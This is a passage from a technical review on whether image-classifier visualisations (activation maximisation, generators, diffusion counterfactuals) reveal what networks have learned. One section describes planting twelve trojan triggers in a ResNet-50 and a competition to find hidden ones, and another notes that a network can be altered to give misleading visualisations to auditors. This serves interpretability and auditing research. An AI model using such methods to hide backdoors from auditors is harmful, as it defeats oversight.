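Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the structure in their pictures came from the generator by changing the classifier and keeping the generator fixed. They trained three CaffeNet networks, each on 2,000 classes. The first 1,000 were the usual ImageNet classes, and the other 1,000 held altered copies of the same photographs. For one network, they cut each photograph into quarters and rejoined them in random order. For another, they changed the order of the colour channels from red, green, blue to blue, red, green. For the third, they blurred the photographs. They then ran DGN-AM on both sets of classes in each network, using the same fc6 generator.

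The units trained on normal photographs often gave coherent objects with natural colours and sharp detail. Those trained on altered photographs gave cut-up objects, swapped colours or washed-out textures, depending on the network. A generator that forced every picture to look normal could not have produced these distortions. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the colour result could help detect a bug that feeds images to a network with the channels in the wrong order. The bug may not show in the network's accuracy, but it would show in the colours of the synthesised pictures.

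So the generator can draw abnormal features when they strongly activate the classifier. In their 2016 paper, Nguyen and colleagues also take the experiments as evidence that the global structure in the pictures from the ordinary CaffeNet did not come from the prior. This does not follow, for a reason they do not discuss.

The ordinary CaffeNet has to tell a table lamp from 999 other kinds of thing, none of which is a lamp with its shade underneath its base. The retrained network has a class for such cut-up lamps. Whole and cut-up lamps have the same colours, materials and parts, so the arrangement of the parts is a large part of what separates the two classes, and training rewards the network for using it. The retrained network may therefore respond to whole lamps because the experiment trained it to tell them from cut-up ones. That would leave open the original question of whether the ordinary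 network does so without such training. The same objection applies to colour order and sharpness, although it matters less there, since few people doubt that ordinary classifiers respond to colour.

In the calculation, a unit for cut-up objects is like a score that rises with spots and falls with legs, such as w = (0.5, −0.5). The search then gives (0.05, −0.05)/λ, which has fewer legs than average. This shows that the prior can produce spots without legs, but it has no bearing on the classifier with weights (1, 0), whose picture has legs even though its score doesn't depend on them.

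Even the retrained network may not have learned the arrangement. Stitching quarters together leaves straight seams through the middle of the image, and the network could use these seams to separate the two sets of classes. A unit for whole lamps might then respond to any image with part of a lampshade and no seam, and the generator could add the rest of the lamp.

A better test would give the whole and cut-up copies of each photograph the same label, leaving 1,000 classes that arrangement does not help to distinguish. A network trained this way would have little reason to use arrangement, and its scores on scrambled photographs would show whether it did. If the generator still produced whole lamps for this network, the whole lamps it produced for the ordinary CaffeNet would not be evidence of learned structure. If it produced scattered pieces instead, the 2016 conclusion would be much stronger.

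### Standing terriers and patches of fur

A second experiment tested whether the method was at fault when its pictures lacked global structure, as with the patches of fur it produced for some dogs. Nguyen and colleagues chose five classes whose generated pictures lacked a canonical view (school bus, tabby cat, Irish terrier, hartebeest and cup), and found that few of the training photographs had one either, from 2% for the school bus to 18% for the cup. They moved the photographs that had one into five new classes, added altered copies to bring all ten classes to the usual size of about 1,300, and trained a network on the resulting 1,005 classes.

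The new units produced canonical pictures, such as a whole school bus with wheels and windows, a terrier standing and a tabby seen from the front. The units for the remaining photographs produced much the same fragments as before.

This is good evidence that the generator can draw a standing terrier, so an inability to draw one doesn't explain why an ordinary terrier unit yields fur. It also reduces the worry that the generator adds legs by itself, because with the ordinary network the generator could have completed the dog but often left the fur as it was.

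This result is weaker evidence that the complete pictures come from the classifier. Here too the label set had changed, and the main difference between a new class and its old one was the view. The new bus class also had only 26 photographs (2% of 1,300), and a network can learn many details that are specific to those photographs and not to buses in general.

Nguyen and colleagues also report the canonical share for five classes whose pictures do usually show a canonical view. It is 19% for the joystick and between 29% and 49% for the others. They take the match between photographs and pictures as a sign that the pictures reflect what the units have learned. But the generator learned to draw from the same photographs, so its training could also explain the match. If most terrier photographs are close-ups, the generator has also learned that fur often fills the frame, and if many lamp photographs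 show the whole lamp, it has learned that shades come with bases. The share also barely separates the two groups of classes, with the cup at 18% in one and the joystick at 19% in the other, and Nguyen and colleagues had picked at least the first five classes by the look of their pictures.

### Other training data and weaker classifiers

A generator and a classifier are less likely to have learned the same correlations if they were trained on different photographs. The ImageNet generator was also used with a scene classifier that had been trained on 2.5 million pictures of places and identified the right kind of scene 50.1% of the time. The generator produced a ballroom for one of the classifier's units and a jail cell for another, so the choice between them must have come from the classifier. But the details inside each room, such as chandeliers or bars, could have come from the generator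 once the classifier's gradient had directed it towards the right sort of place. ImageNet has a class for prisons, and many of its other photographs have rooms, lawns and crowds in the background.

Earlier research provided an independent check on units inside the scene network. Researchers had slid a patch over real photographs, recorded where covering something lowered a unit's activation, and asked people to name what the important regions had in common. The DGN-AM pictures generally matched those names. Because the covering test doesn't use a generator, this agreement is stronger evidence of what the units detect than any number of coherent pictures. However, it concerns units that respond to single objects, so it doesn't show how the network combines them. For one unit that people had labelled "TV screens", the synthetic pictures also showed people on the screen, and Nguyen and colleagues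 concluded that the unit responds to them too. This conclusion has the same weakness as the lawn mower argument, because the generator might have added the people.

The ImageNet generator produced decent but less sharp pictures for a network trained to classify human activities, using 13,320 videos in 101 categories. The network's design differed a good deal from CaffeNet, and its training frames centred on people, so we cannot tell from this experiment which difference made the pictures less sharp.

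The pictures for the networks trained on 10% and 25% of ImageNet were worse than the standard network's but still recognisable. Both networks received as many updates as the standard network and reached 100% accuracy on their own training photographs, so they had largely memorised them. Nguyen and colleagues count the recognisable pictures in the method's favour, because they mean that the generator also works with poorly trained networks. That is a drawback for anyone using the pictures to judge a classifier, since the generator may be making up for what the classifier lacks.

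They also ran the search on copies of a single network saved every 10,000 steps of training. The pictures began blurry and grew clearer as accuracy rose over the first 200,000 steps. Those for "swimming trunks" at first showed people against a blue ocean, and changed to the garment itself only at around 300,000 steps. Because the generator stayed the same, the change must have come from the classifier. In the calculation's notation, two classifiers with weights w and w′ give pictures that differ by Σ(w − w′)/λ, which is zero when the weights are equal. We still can't tell from one picture what came from the classifier and what came from the prior, but if two pictures made with the same prior and settings differ, the classifiers must differ too.

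### Classifiers that have nothing to show

One control is to run the search on an untrained classifier. *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation* (2016) argues that if an untrained network allows the same visualisation as a trained one, the visualisation helps us understand the network's architecture and not its training. Its experiments included producing convincing textures by matching the activations of a VGG network with random weights.

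Running the search on an untrained classifier would show how much of the images' coherence comes from the generator alone. The untrained classifier's units still have gradients, so the search would still produce images. If these images showed whole objects, then wholeness would not be evidence of learning. The objects would be very unlikely to match their labels, though, so a match would still have to come from training.

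A network trained on photographs with randomly assigned labels is a stricter control. It can develop useful filters for edges and textures and memorise its training set, but the photographs in each class have nothing in common for it to learn. Comparing its pictures with those from a properly trained network would separate the effect of learning about classes from that of having well-formed filters. The network trained on 10% of ImageNet is a mild version of this control, because it had also memorised its photographs, but with correct labels.

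Activation maximisation isn't hard to run on an untrained network. *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021) ran it on a randomly initialised ResNet-50 and on one trained only on artificial images of overlapping shapes. But the purpose was to make training images for other networks, and the search did not go through a trained generator.

Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, came closer to the control that is needed. They took an InceptionV1 network, another name for GoogLeNet, that had learned ImageNet, and trained it further on CelebA's celebrity faces. To visualise a channel z (a set of units that apply the same filter across the image) they searched through StyleGAN2, a generator of realistic faces, for

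w* = argmax [F_z(G(w)) − λ‖w − ŵ‖²].

Here w is the generator's code, F_z is the channel's average activation on a reduced copy of the face, and ŵ is the code at the centre of the generator's range, where the search starts. The researchers then damaged one channel by reversing the sign of its largest weights, first one, then two, and so on up to 39. Most of the reversals changed the face little, and a few changed it greatly. Eventually the search could not move away from ŵ.

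The starting picture, G(ŵ), is already a complete and realistic face, and none of its structure comes from the channel. Only the differences between the result and that face can be evidence about the network, and a viewer who sees only the final picture can't tell what they are. Showing the starting picture beside the result is easy and would help with any generator.

They also followed the network through its new training without a face generator, using the method of *Feature Visualization*, which represents a picture as a sum of waves and contains no faces. Before this training, the higher layers had rarely shown anything like facial features, but recognisable ones appeared after only 100 to 600 celebrity photographs. The architecture and the search were the same throughout, so the faces must have come from the training.

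### One generator and several classifiers

Diffusion models make it easy to pair one generator with different classifiers. Augustin and colleagues produced counterfactuals of the same photographs with four strong ImageNet classifiers: a vision transformer, two ConvNeXt networks and a large transformer called EVA02. The choice of classifier often strongly affected the result. Because the photograph, target class and generator stayed the same and the sampler adds no fresh noise, the differences must come mainly from the classifiers, with a small contribution from the random crops used during the search. Features that all four counterfactuals share could still come from either the classifiers or the generator.

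Each counterfactual also had a baseline made without the classifier, the picture produced by only swapping the class name in the caption. For the units that respond to water, the baseline was pictures made from the prompt "water" alone. These activated the units much less than the best training photographs did, while pictures made after the search activated them much more. In both cases, only what the search changed can count as evidence about the classifier. Some of those changes may still be incidental, because adjusting the text input to add one feature may bring in others that usually go with it.

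A search for disagreement between two classifiers removes more of the shared contribution. Applied to the two classifiers in the table, it maximises (w − w′)·x under the same penalty, and gives

Σ(0.5, −0.5)/λ = (0.05, −0.05)/λ.

The direction is correct, with more spots and fewer legs, but the effect is a tenth of what it would be with independent parts. Weakening the prior makes the effect larger, without also strengthening a shared picture of a whole animal that would obscure it. With a real generator, a weaker prior also lets in more unrealistic pictures. The comparison also won't show a structure that both classifiers have or both lack.

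When looking for images that fooled CLIP, Augustin and colleagues also tried replacing the second classifier, a ConvNeXt, with a vision transformer. This made little difference to the errors they found, which rules out a peculiarity of the ConvNeXt as the cause and supports their view that the errors come from CLIP.

### One classifier and several priors

The complementary control keeps the same classifier and changes the prior. Szabó and colleagues did this for the top convolutional layer of their face network, comparing the StyleGAN2 pictures with those made from waves. Distinctive facial features often appeared in both, to the point that the two pictures seemed to show the same imaginary person. A face generator will draw a nose for any channel, but if a particular nose also appears in a search with no built-in faces, it probably reflects the network.

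The comparison also showed that some features that recurred over many runs, such as the person's gender, were artefacts of the search. Repeating a search from new random numbers is a common way to check a result, but here it gave false reassurance because every run had the same bias.

Nguyen and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2016 for hidden units of CaffeNet. They compared their pictures with others made from averaged photographs and hand-written rules, and the two methods often agreed about what a unit detects. However, averaged photographs contain real layouts, so agreement about layout is not very informative. Agreement between two diffusion models trained on similar collections of captioned photographs would have the same problem, because both have learned that lampshades sit on bases and both would add the base. The difference between the priors' correlations matters more than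 the number of priors.

People make nearly all of these comparisons by eye. Szabó and colleagues warn that people tend to make up stories when information is ambiguous, and say that any claim about a network needs quantitative follow-up. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside diffusion models, still relies on qualitative judgement because there is no accepted measure of how interpretable a picture is. It uses five fixed random seeds per feature and shows each visualisation next to images from the dataset and the results of strengthening the feature during generation. These precautions make selective reporting harder, but they do not separate the model's contribution from the prior's.

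### Letting the parts vary separately

The table gives the right answer straight away when the correlation is zero, which suggests using a prior in which the parts vary independently. One could train a generator on composite images in which coats, legs and backgrounds appear in every combination, but its images would be less realistic. It would routinely produce images such as a spotted coat without legs, which are unusual for the classifier, so the classifier's response to them may not be a reliable guide to its response to photographs.

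An existing generator can produce some unusual combinations. Nguyen and colleagues searched for pictures that activated two units about equally, and got a brambling with a gazelle's horns and a brambling in the colours of a goldfish. So a strong enough signal from the classifier can override the generator's correlations, but a classifier that ignores legs provides no signal about legs.

The classifier's contribution is easier to isolate in Nguyen and colleagues' work on video. They synthesised 160-frame clips for the activity network. Their generator drew single images and had never learned how one frame follows another, so a smooth sequence could only have come from the classifier. The clips were collections of loosely related frames, such as separate moments of a basketball game. This suggested that the network ignored the order of events, and they confirmed it on real videos, where shuffling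 the frames hardly changed the classification.

Starting a diffusion model from a chosen photograph can separate what the classifier has learned from what the generator adds. Earlier research had found that an ImageNet classifier treats a certain look of the water surface as evidence for "great white shark". Sharks and water appear together in photographs, so a search that starts from noise might well draw both. Augustin and colleagues started instead from pictures of a fireboat and an American alligator and raised the component of the class score that responds to the water. The resulting change in the water surface was enough to make the classifier answer "great white shark", even though the boat and the alligator were still in plain view and the generator had added no part of a shark.

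### Taking the part away

The last column of the table suggests a test that works even when the prior has drawn the legs for both classifiers. The test is to remove the legs from the finished picture, leave the rest unchanged, and see whether the score falls. In the example, the spots-only classifier's score stays the same and the other classifier's score falls by half, however strong the correlation that put the legs there.

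Nguyen and colleagues describe a test of this kind in the survey, on a network that writes captions. They searched for pictures that would make it produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees but no birds. The generator can draw birds very well, as the bramblings show, so its limits probably don't explain their absence. They then took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and erased the bird with Photoshop. The caption still mentioned a bird, which confirmed, at least for that image, that branches were enough, as the synthetic pictures had suggested.

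A heat map gives a rougher answer without any editing. Augustin and colleagues used one to estimate how much of a unit's activation came from outside the main object in their diffusion pictures. The share was 77% to 86% for four units that earlier researchers had labelled spurious, and 31% to 50% for four they had labelled as responding to the object itself. The difference is in the expected direction, but Augustin and colleagues acknowledge that their search raised the outside share for every unit because it kept the object nearly fixed and changed mainly the background.

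Removing a part from a synthetic picture tells us about photographs only if the classifier processes the two in a similar way. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) tested this for class pictures that the method of *Feature Visualization* produced from Inception-V1. If a picture for "cat" shows what the network responds to in cats, it should activate much the same units as cat photographs do. The similarity between one cat photograph and another is the upper limit for this comparison. The pictures failed this check, and the paper concludes that such visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. These pictures used a hand-written prior, and pictures from a good generator might do better, but they need the same check before any part is removed.

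Removing the legs also leaves a space that has to be filled. A grey patch may lower the score simply because it looks unlike anything in a photograph. A diffusion model can fill the space with plausible grass, but it may alter the coat along the edges or redraw the legs. Removing an equally large piece of background in the same way provides a baseline, because any drop in the score it causes is probably an effect of the editing.

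## Testing the images against planted features and human predictions

Removing a part from a picture tests only one feature, which someone must already suspect. To judge a whole method, researchers need cases where they already know what the classifier responds to. With an ordinary classifier they don't, so they can't tell whether a picture of a lamp with its shade correctly shows what the classifier has learned. They can instead plant an association in the network and see whether people can find it from the pictures. They can also leave the network unchanged, ask people to predict from the pictures how it will respond to photographs, and check the predictions by running it. Nguyen and colleagues tried an early form of planting when they retrained networks on scrambled photographs, but they judged the results by eye.

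### Twelve planted triggers

A trojan is an association that someone deliberately trains into a network so that a particular feature, the trigger, produces a wrong label. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted twelve trojans in a ResNet-50 by altering a small share of the images or labels in ImageNet and training the network for two more passes through the dataset. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by 2.9 percentage points. They used four triggers of each kind, and the last column shows how often the triggers worked on new images.

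| Kind of trigger | Change to the training data | Example | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Paste a small picture into 1 image in 3,000 and change the label | A smiley makes any image a "bullfrog" | 92.0–98.0 |
| Style | Redraw 1 image in 3,000 in a given texture and change the label | Elephant skin makes any image "ice cream" | 82.0–100 |
| Natural feature | Change only the label of photographs that already contain an object, about 1 in 1,500 | A fork makes any image a "cicada" | 30.8–42.8 |

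Half of the patch and style triggers worked on only one class. For example, the network labeled a red wolf "goose" when the image contained a strawberry. For every altered wolf image, Casper and colleagues also added a strawberry to an image of something else and kept that image's original label, so the network had to learn the combination of wolf and strawberry.

They then compared nine ways of making or finding pictures that might reveal the triggers. Two methods adjusted pixels to find a patch that changes how the network labels other images. One of these, TABOR, was designed to detect trojans. Four used ordinary activation maximisation and drew the picture either as a sum of waves, as in *Feature Visualization*, or with a CPPN, as in many of the 2014 fooling images. For each way of drawing, one method maximised the logit of the target class and the other maximised ten inner units that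 strongly raise it. Two more methods used a trained image generator to draw the patch, and the last searched for real pictures that the network represents similarly to such patches.

For each trigger, every method produced 100 pictures, and the researchers kept the ten that best met the method's own objective. For each method, a separate group of 100 people saw its pictures and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. No group averaged above 50% correct. The CPPN search on the class logit, the two generator methods and the search for real pictures did best, while TABOR and both wave-based searches did worst. Pictures of inner units helped less than pictures of the class. Another group saw the pictures from all nine methods together and did slightly better than any other group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

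Most of these methods differ in more than their image prior, but two kinds are similar enough to compare. Both search for a patch that changes the label of an arbitrary photograph, one by adjusting pixels and the other through a generator. The generator did better, which is good evidence that restricting the search to realistic images can help people find what a network responds to. A generator isn't essential, though, since the CPPN search also did well and a CPPN contains no photographs. The poor result for waves may be partly due to the network, because researchers had developed that method on GoogLeNet.

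This test measures whether the trigger appears in a picture, but not how much else the generator has added. If a generator draws the fork beside a plate of food, people will still pick "fork", even if the network ignores the plate. Such additions were the main worry about the pictures of whole lamps and standing dogs.

Casper and colleagues also warn that trojans tend to be unusually strong associations, so they may be much easier to find than faults that arise on their own. But the searches had to work without any example of the trigger. When the researchers gave 16 heat-map methods images containing the trigger, most struggled to locate it better than a simple edge detector.

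### Four secret triggers

The same network contained four more natural-feature trojans, which the researchers kept secret for a competition. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report the results in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*. Entrants could try to beat the previous best success rate of 49% on the twelve known triggers, and could try to name the secret ones by any means. The entry RFLA-Gen2 set a new record on the known triggers. It trains an image generator to draw patches that produce the target label without resembling the target class. The guesses for the secret triggers are listed below, with the true trigger in brackets after each target class.

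| Entry | Lawn mower (spoon) | Drum (carrot) | Coho salmon (chair) | Punching bag (potted plant) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNAFUE: real pictures | Spoon | Barrel | White dog | Boxing gloves |
| Prototype Generation: pixels | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Christmas tree |
| FEUD: pixels, then a diffusion model | Spoon | Basket | Chair | Potted plant |
| RFLA-Gen2: image generator | Wooden spoon | Carrot | Chair | Flowerpot |
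| TextCAVs: words only | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |

In some of the mistakes, the search had probably found things that the network associated with the class before anyone tampered with it. Barrels and baskets look like drums, and boxing gloves go with punching bags. Prototype Generation also reports that maximising the class logit brought out the ordinary features of the class and hid the planted one. Changing the objective to address this did not remove the tendency. A search can therefore correctly identify what raises a score and still miss the feature that an investigator needs to know about.

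The two entries that named all four triggers compared the altered network with a clean one. TextCAVs, which makes no pictures, ranks words by how much more the altered network's class score responds to them than the clean network's does. RFLA-Gen2 also uses differences between the two networks' predictions. Such comparisons remove what the networks have in common, as does a search for disagreement between two classifiers. However, someone studying an ordinary classifier rarely has a copy without the fault.

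FEUD produced the most realistic pictures and named three of the four. It optimises a patch in pixels, uses CLIP to describe the patch, and then gives both the patch and the description to a diffusion model to redraw. This is a limited test of diffusion models as a constraint, because the diffusion model is used only after the search. If the description is wrong, the redrawn picture may be a convincing image of the wrong thing.

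Across the two studies, people found every patch and natural-feature trigger with at least one method, but the style triggers remained hard to find. A weak association can't explain this, because style triggers changed the label of at least 82% of images, whereas the chair worked on only 17.6% and four of the five entries still named it. Casper and colleagues suggest that current methods may be unable to show styles clearly, or that people may be unable to identify these particular styles. Activation maximisation can draw texture, as the patches of terrier fur showed, so perhaps the difficulty is telling a planted texture from those the class already has. This matters for the missing-structure explanation, because failing to find a texture in the pictures is weak evidence that the classifier doesn't use it.

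### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

A prediction test needs no tampering, so it can cover features that a network learned by itself. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran one on inner units of GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that excite a unit strongly and nine that excite it least, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The reference images were either synthetic pictures made with the method from *Feature Visualization* or photographs from ImageNet.

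The ten participants were right 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs. Without any reference images, they were close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average. The gap was wider in a second experiment with 23 people, who were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than lay people. Units chosen for their clear images were not significantly easier than random ones, so publishing selected units may be less misleading than critics had feared.

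The synthetic pictures are therefore informative, but a handful of photographs is more informative. One could object that the photographs have an unfair advantage, because the images to be judged are photographs too. As with the lawn mower on grass, a participant can match the background without knowing whether the unit responds to it. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are meant to predict behaviour on natural images. That is reasonable if prediction is the only goal, but it doesn't address the usual claim that synthetic pictures isolate the feature that makes the unit respond.

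### Predicting the effect of covering a part

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim directly. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a grey or coloured square over part of it. The square was placed where it lowered the unit's activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that excited the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to a dog's eye rather than the whole face should do well.

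Each of five groups of 50 people had different reference images.

| Reference images | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Synthetic pictures | 67 |
| Photographs, a mixture, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch | 66–67 |
| None | 60 |

The synthetic pictures helped a little, but no more than the photographs did. Choosing the copy with the main object least covered was right about 63% of the time, so most of the score required no knowledge of the unit. Two of the researchers who had designed the test took it and scored only one to six percentage points higher than the other participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The squares were all the same size, and a square can cover several features or only part of one, so a finer test might show a difference between the methods. This test gives no sign that synthetic pictures are better at showing causes, at least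 with that hand-written image prior.

### Newer networks and less extreme photographs

*Feature Visualization* dates from 2017 and GoogLeNet from 2014. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested whether newer networks are easier to understand in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. They repeated the task with two photographs on 767 units in nine networks, with more than 1,900 participants. The networks included a ConvNeXt, a vision transformer, two versions of CLIP and a robust ResNet-50.

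With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, and none of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet. Synthetic pictures helped less than photographs wherever the researchers tested both. They made no synthetic pictures for the transformers because they knew of no generally accepted way to make them. The robust ResNet-50's synthetic pictures helped significantly more than those of any other network except GoogLeNet. This fits the observation that the gradients of robust classifiers tend to follow visible features.

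They then gave participants a harder version of the task, using units from an ordinary ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50. Earlier, participants had compared the photographs in ImageNet that activated a unit most and least. The new photographs came from slightly less extreme parts of the range, starting at the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply when the references were photographs and fell almost to chance when they were synthetic pictures. Seeing a picture of what activates a unit most seems to give people little help in predicting its response to photographs that activate it somewhat less.

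The search method may explain part of the poor result for newer networks. Zimmermann and colleagues automatically chose the number of steps and the strength of the diversity rule for each network but left the rest of the method unchanged, and Fel and colleagues found that this method fails on newer classifiers. Zimmermann and colleagues also didn't test trained generators or diffusion models. The DiG-IN user study included diffusion images, but participants didn't predict the classifier's behavior.

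Even a perfect prediction of a unit's activation would not show what the classifier relies on. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, found that an image can strongly activate a unit that contributes little to the classifier's decision about that image. This problem affects photographs chosen by activation as much as synthetic images.

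### Guessing the label of a fooling image

People can also try to predict a classifier's label for an image that makes no sense to them. Nguyen and colleagues had called their 2014 images unrecognisable but did not formally test how people would label them. Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed 48 of the CPPN images to about 200 people and told them that a machine had named each one. For each image, participants chose between AlexNet's label and the label of another image in the set. They picked AlexNet's label 74% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and preferred it for 45 of the 48 images.

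Similar colours could explain much of this, since a round golden blob looks more like a bagel than a pinwheel. Zhou and Firestone therefore asked people to choose between AlexNet's first and second choices, such as "bagel" and "pretzel". People still tended to agree with the network on 71% of the images. When participants could choose from all 48 labels, the network's label was among their five most popular choices for 63% of the images, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The result was similar when the question was "What is this?", with no mention of a machine.

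They also used eight of the images that look like television static. Participants saw a label with five photographs of the class and picked the static image that they thought matched. For each of the eight, participants chose correctly more often than the one time in eight expected from guessing. Eight images is a small sample, but the result suggests that even some static images contain a faint visible trace of their class. On close inspection, several have a small blotch near the middle that resembles an object.

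Given these results, "unrecognisable" should be used more narrowly. Most people would not name the class unprompted, and Zhou and Firestone think it unlikely that participants truly recognised most of the images. Given a list of labels, however, people can often work out which one the network chose. Zhou and Firestone compare this with seeing a dog in a cloud without mistaking the cloud for a dog. A classifier with a fixed set of classes cannot express the difference between looking like a dog and being one.

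People who had not been told the label of a CPPN image could often pick it from a list too, which strengthens the case for missing structure. This doesn't rule out far-off class regions, because a label can be the best guess on a list without justifying 99% confidence. The test also can't show whether the same network uses the shape of a baseball as well when a photograph contains one. The nearly black images that Gupta and colleagues made in 2025 would be a harder test.

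### Whether the network treats the pictures like photographs

Even a picture that people find helpful may excite a class logit by an unusual route through the network. *Don't trust your eyes* measures this layer by layer. For each layer of GoogLeNet, the researchers compared the activations that two images produce, using a rank correlation, and put the result on a scale:

similarity = (s_picture − s_different) / (s_same − s_different).

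Here s_picture compares a synthetic class picture with photographs of that class, s_same compares photographs of one class with each other, and s_different compares photographs of different classes. A value of 1 means the network processes the picture as it does a typical photograph of the class, while a value of 0 means, for example, that a synthetic cat is no closer to photographs of cats than photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas are.

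The similarity was close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. This matters little in the early layers, because a picture may have unusual colours and edges and still show the right object. It is more worrying in the middle layers, because researchers use these pictures to argue that such layers detect parts of objects. The later rise is less reassuring than it looks, because the search pushes the class logit up directly, so activations in the layers just below it have to become more cat-like however the signal reached them.

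A picture from a trained generator could pass the check even if parts of it don't matter to the classifier, because the generator's additions would also make it resemble a photograph. *Don't trust your eyes* also shows that someone with access to a network can alter it to produce misleading visualisations while barely changing its behaviour on photographs. An auditor who did not train the network therefore can't rely on the pictures alone.

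### What a maximum can reveal

There is a mathematical limit as well. Suppose a search works perfectly and returns the images with the highest and lowest scores, together with the scores themselves. Take a classifier whose score depends on how much spotted coat and how much of the legs an image shows, each measured from 0 to 1. Two possible scores are

f₁ = 0.9 × spots + 0.1 × legs and f₂ = 0.1 × spots + 0.9 × legs.

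Both outputs are highest, at 1, for a spotted animal with legs, and lowest, at 0, for an image with neither spots nor legs. The searches return the same pictures and scores, even though a spotted coat without legs scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. Restricting the search to realistic images doesn't reveal this difference, because the whole animal is already the best image for both.

*Don't trust your eyes* proves that, in general, no rule that uses only the two extreme images and their scores can guarantee a better prediction of a neural network's score than guessing the midpoint. If the highest score is M and the lowest is m, the midpoint is wrong by at most (M − m)/2. For any such rule, some network has exactly those extremes and a score that differs from the prediction by at least (M − m)/2 on some input. No such rule is even guaranteed to tell whether a new image's score is closer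 to M or m. Extra knowledge about the network can change this, such as a tight limit on how fast its score can vary between similar images.

The theorem concerns guarantees over all possible networks, and trained networks may behave far better than the worst case. Participants did reach 82% with synthetic pictures when telling high activations from low ones, but they were judging photographs from the two ends of the range, where pictures of the extremes should help most. The theorem also assumes that the search returns only the extremes. In the earlier calculation with uncorrelated parts, a known penalty on a linear score gave a picture proportional to the weights, which would distinguish f₁ from f₂. With a deep network and a trained generator, the score is not linear and the penalty is not known. *Don't trust your eyes* therefore recommends using the pictures to suggest what a unit might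 respond to, and other methods to confirm it.

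## Far-off regions of high confidence and training that removes them

The searches described so far leave the classifier unchanged and restrict the images. Researchers can instead retrain the classifier to give lower scores to images unlike photographs, and then let the search change any pixel without restriction. If whole objects appear, they can't have come from an image generator, because this search doesn't use one. The classifier probably already had the structure needed to produce them, but high-scoring regions far from photographs kept unrestricted searches from revealing it. However, the retraining itself may have taught the classifier that structure.

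### Why confidence grows away from the data

Take a linear classifier with two classes and no constant terms. The difference between its two logits, called the margin, is m = w·x, and the softmax turns it into a confidence of

1 / (1 + e^(−m)).

An image with a margin of 2 gets a confidence of 0.881. Multiplying all its pixel values by 5 raises the margin to 10 and the confidence to 0.99995, although the pattern stays the same. Confidence rises with distance from the boundary between the classes, whether or not any training image lies nearby.

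Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that much the same happens in deep networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network cuts the space of inputs into finitely many flat-sided regions. Within each region, the logits are a linear function plus a constant,

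f(x) = Vx + a,

where V has one row for each class. The theorem requires that no two rows of V are identical in any region. Then for almost every input x and any ε > 0, there is a factor α > 0 and a class k such that

p(k | αx) ≥ 1 − ε,

and the confidence tends to one as α grows. Hein and colleagues consider the condition very weak, since a normally trained network would hardly ever violate it. The result also covers convolutional and residual layers and the usual kinds of pooling.

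The proof follows a ray from the origin through x. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never re-enter it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray eventually enters one and stays there. In that region, the logit of class k is α(v_k·x) + a_k, where v_k is the class's row of V. As α grows, the gap between the logit of the class with the largest v_k·x and every other logit grows linearly, so the constants become negligible and that class's softmax probability approaches one. ("Almost every" excludes inputs for which two classes tie.) Dividing all the logits by a fixed number, a common correction for overconfidence, only means that α has to be larger to reach the same confidence.

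RBF networks do not have this fault, as Goodfellow and colleagues had noted. Their logits are sums of bumps centred on the training images x_l:

f_k(x) = Σ_l β_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²).

Far from all the training images, every bump fades and the K classes become equally likely. Hein and colleagues proved that each probability is within ε of 1/K once the squared distance to the nearest training image reaches

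(1/γ) log(A / log(1 + Kε)),

where A is the largest total difference between two classes' weights β.

The ReLU theorem does not by itself explain fooling images, because pixel values have a fixed range and nobody can multiply an image by an arbitrarily large factor. It also does not cover vision transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear, yet Gupta and colleagues found their transformer the easiest of three classifiers to fool with noise. The evidence for real images comes from experiments. Hein and colleagues took a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and multiplied random noise by a growing factor until the confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1. They then clipped the pixel values back to the permitted range, and 99.9% of the images still had a confidence above 95%. (With a factor of 8, about seven values in eight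 end up at the maximum, so these are nearly white pictures with coloured specks.)

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the size of the confident regions within the permitted range. They started from random static, used gradient ascent until the confidence in a class passed 90%, and repeated this to collect many such images. Then they computed

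(Σ λ_j)² / Σ λ_j²,

where λ_j is the variance of the images along their j-th main direction. This number is 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and equals the number of pixel values if it is spread evenly. For CIFAR-10 it was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, against about 10 for the photographs of a class. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it was over 130,000 out of 150,528.

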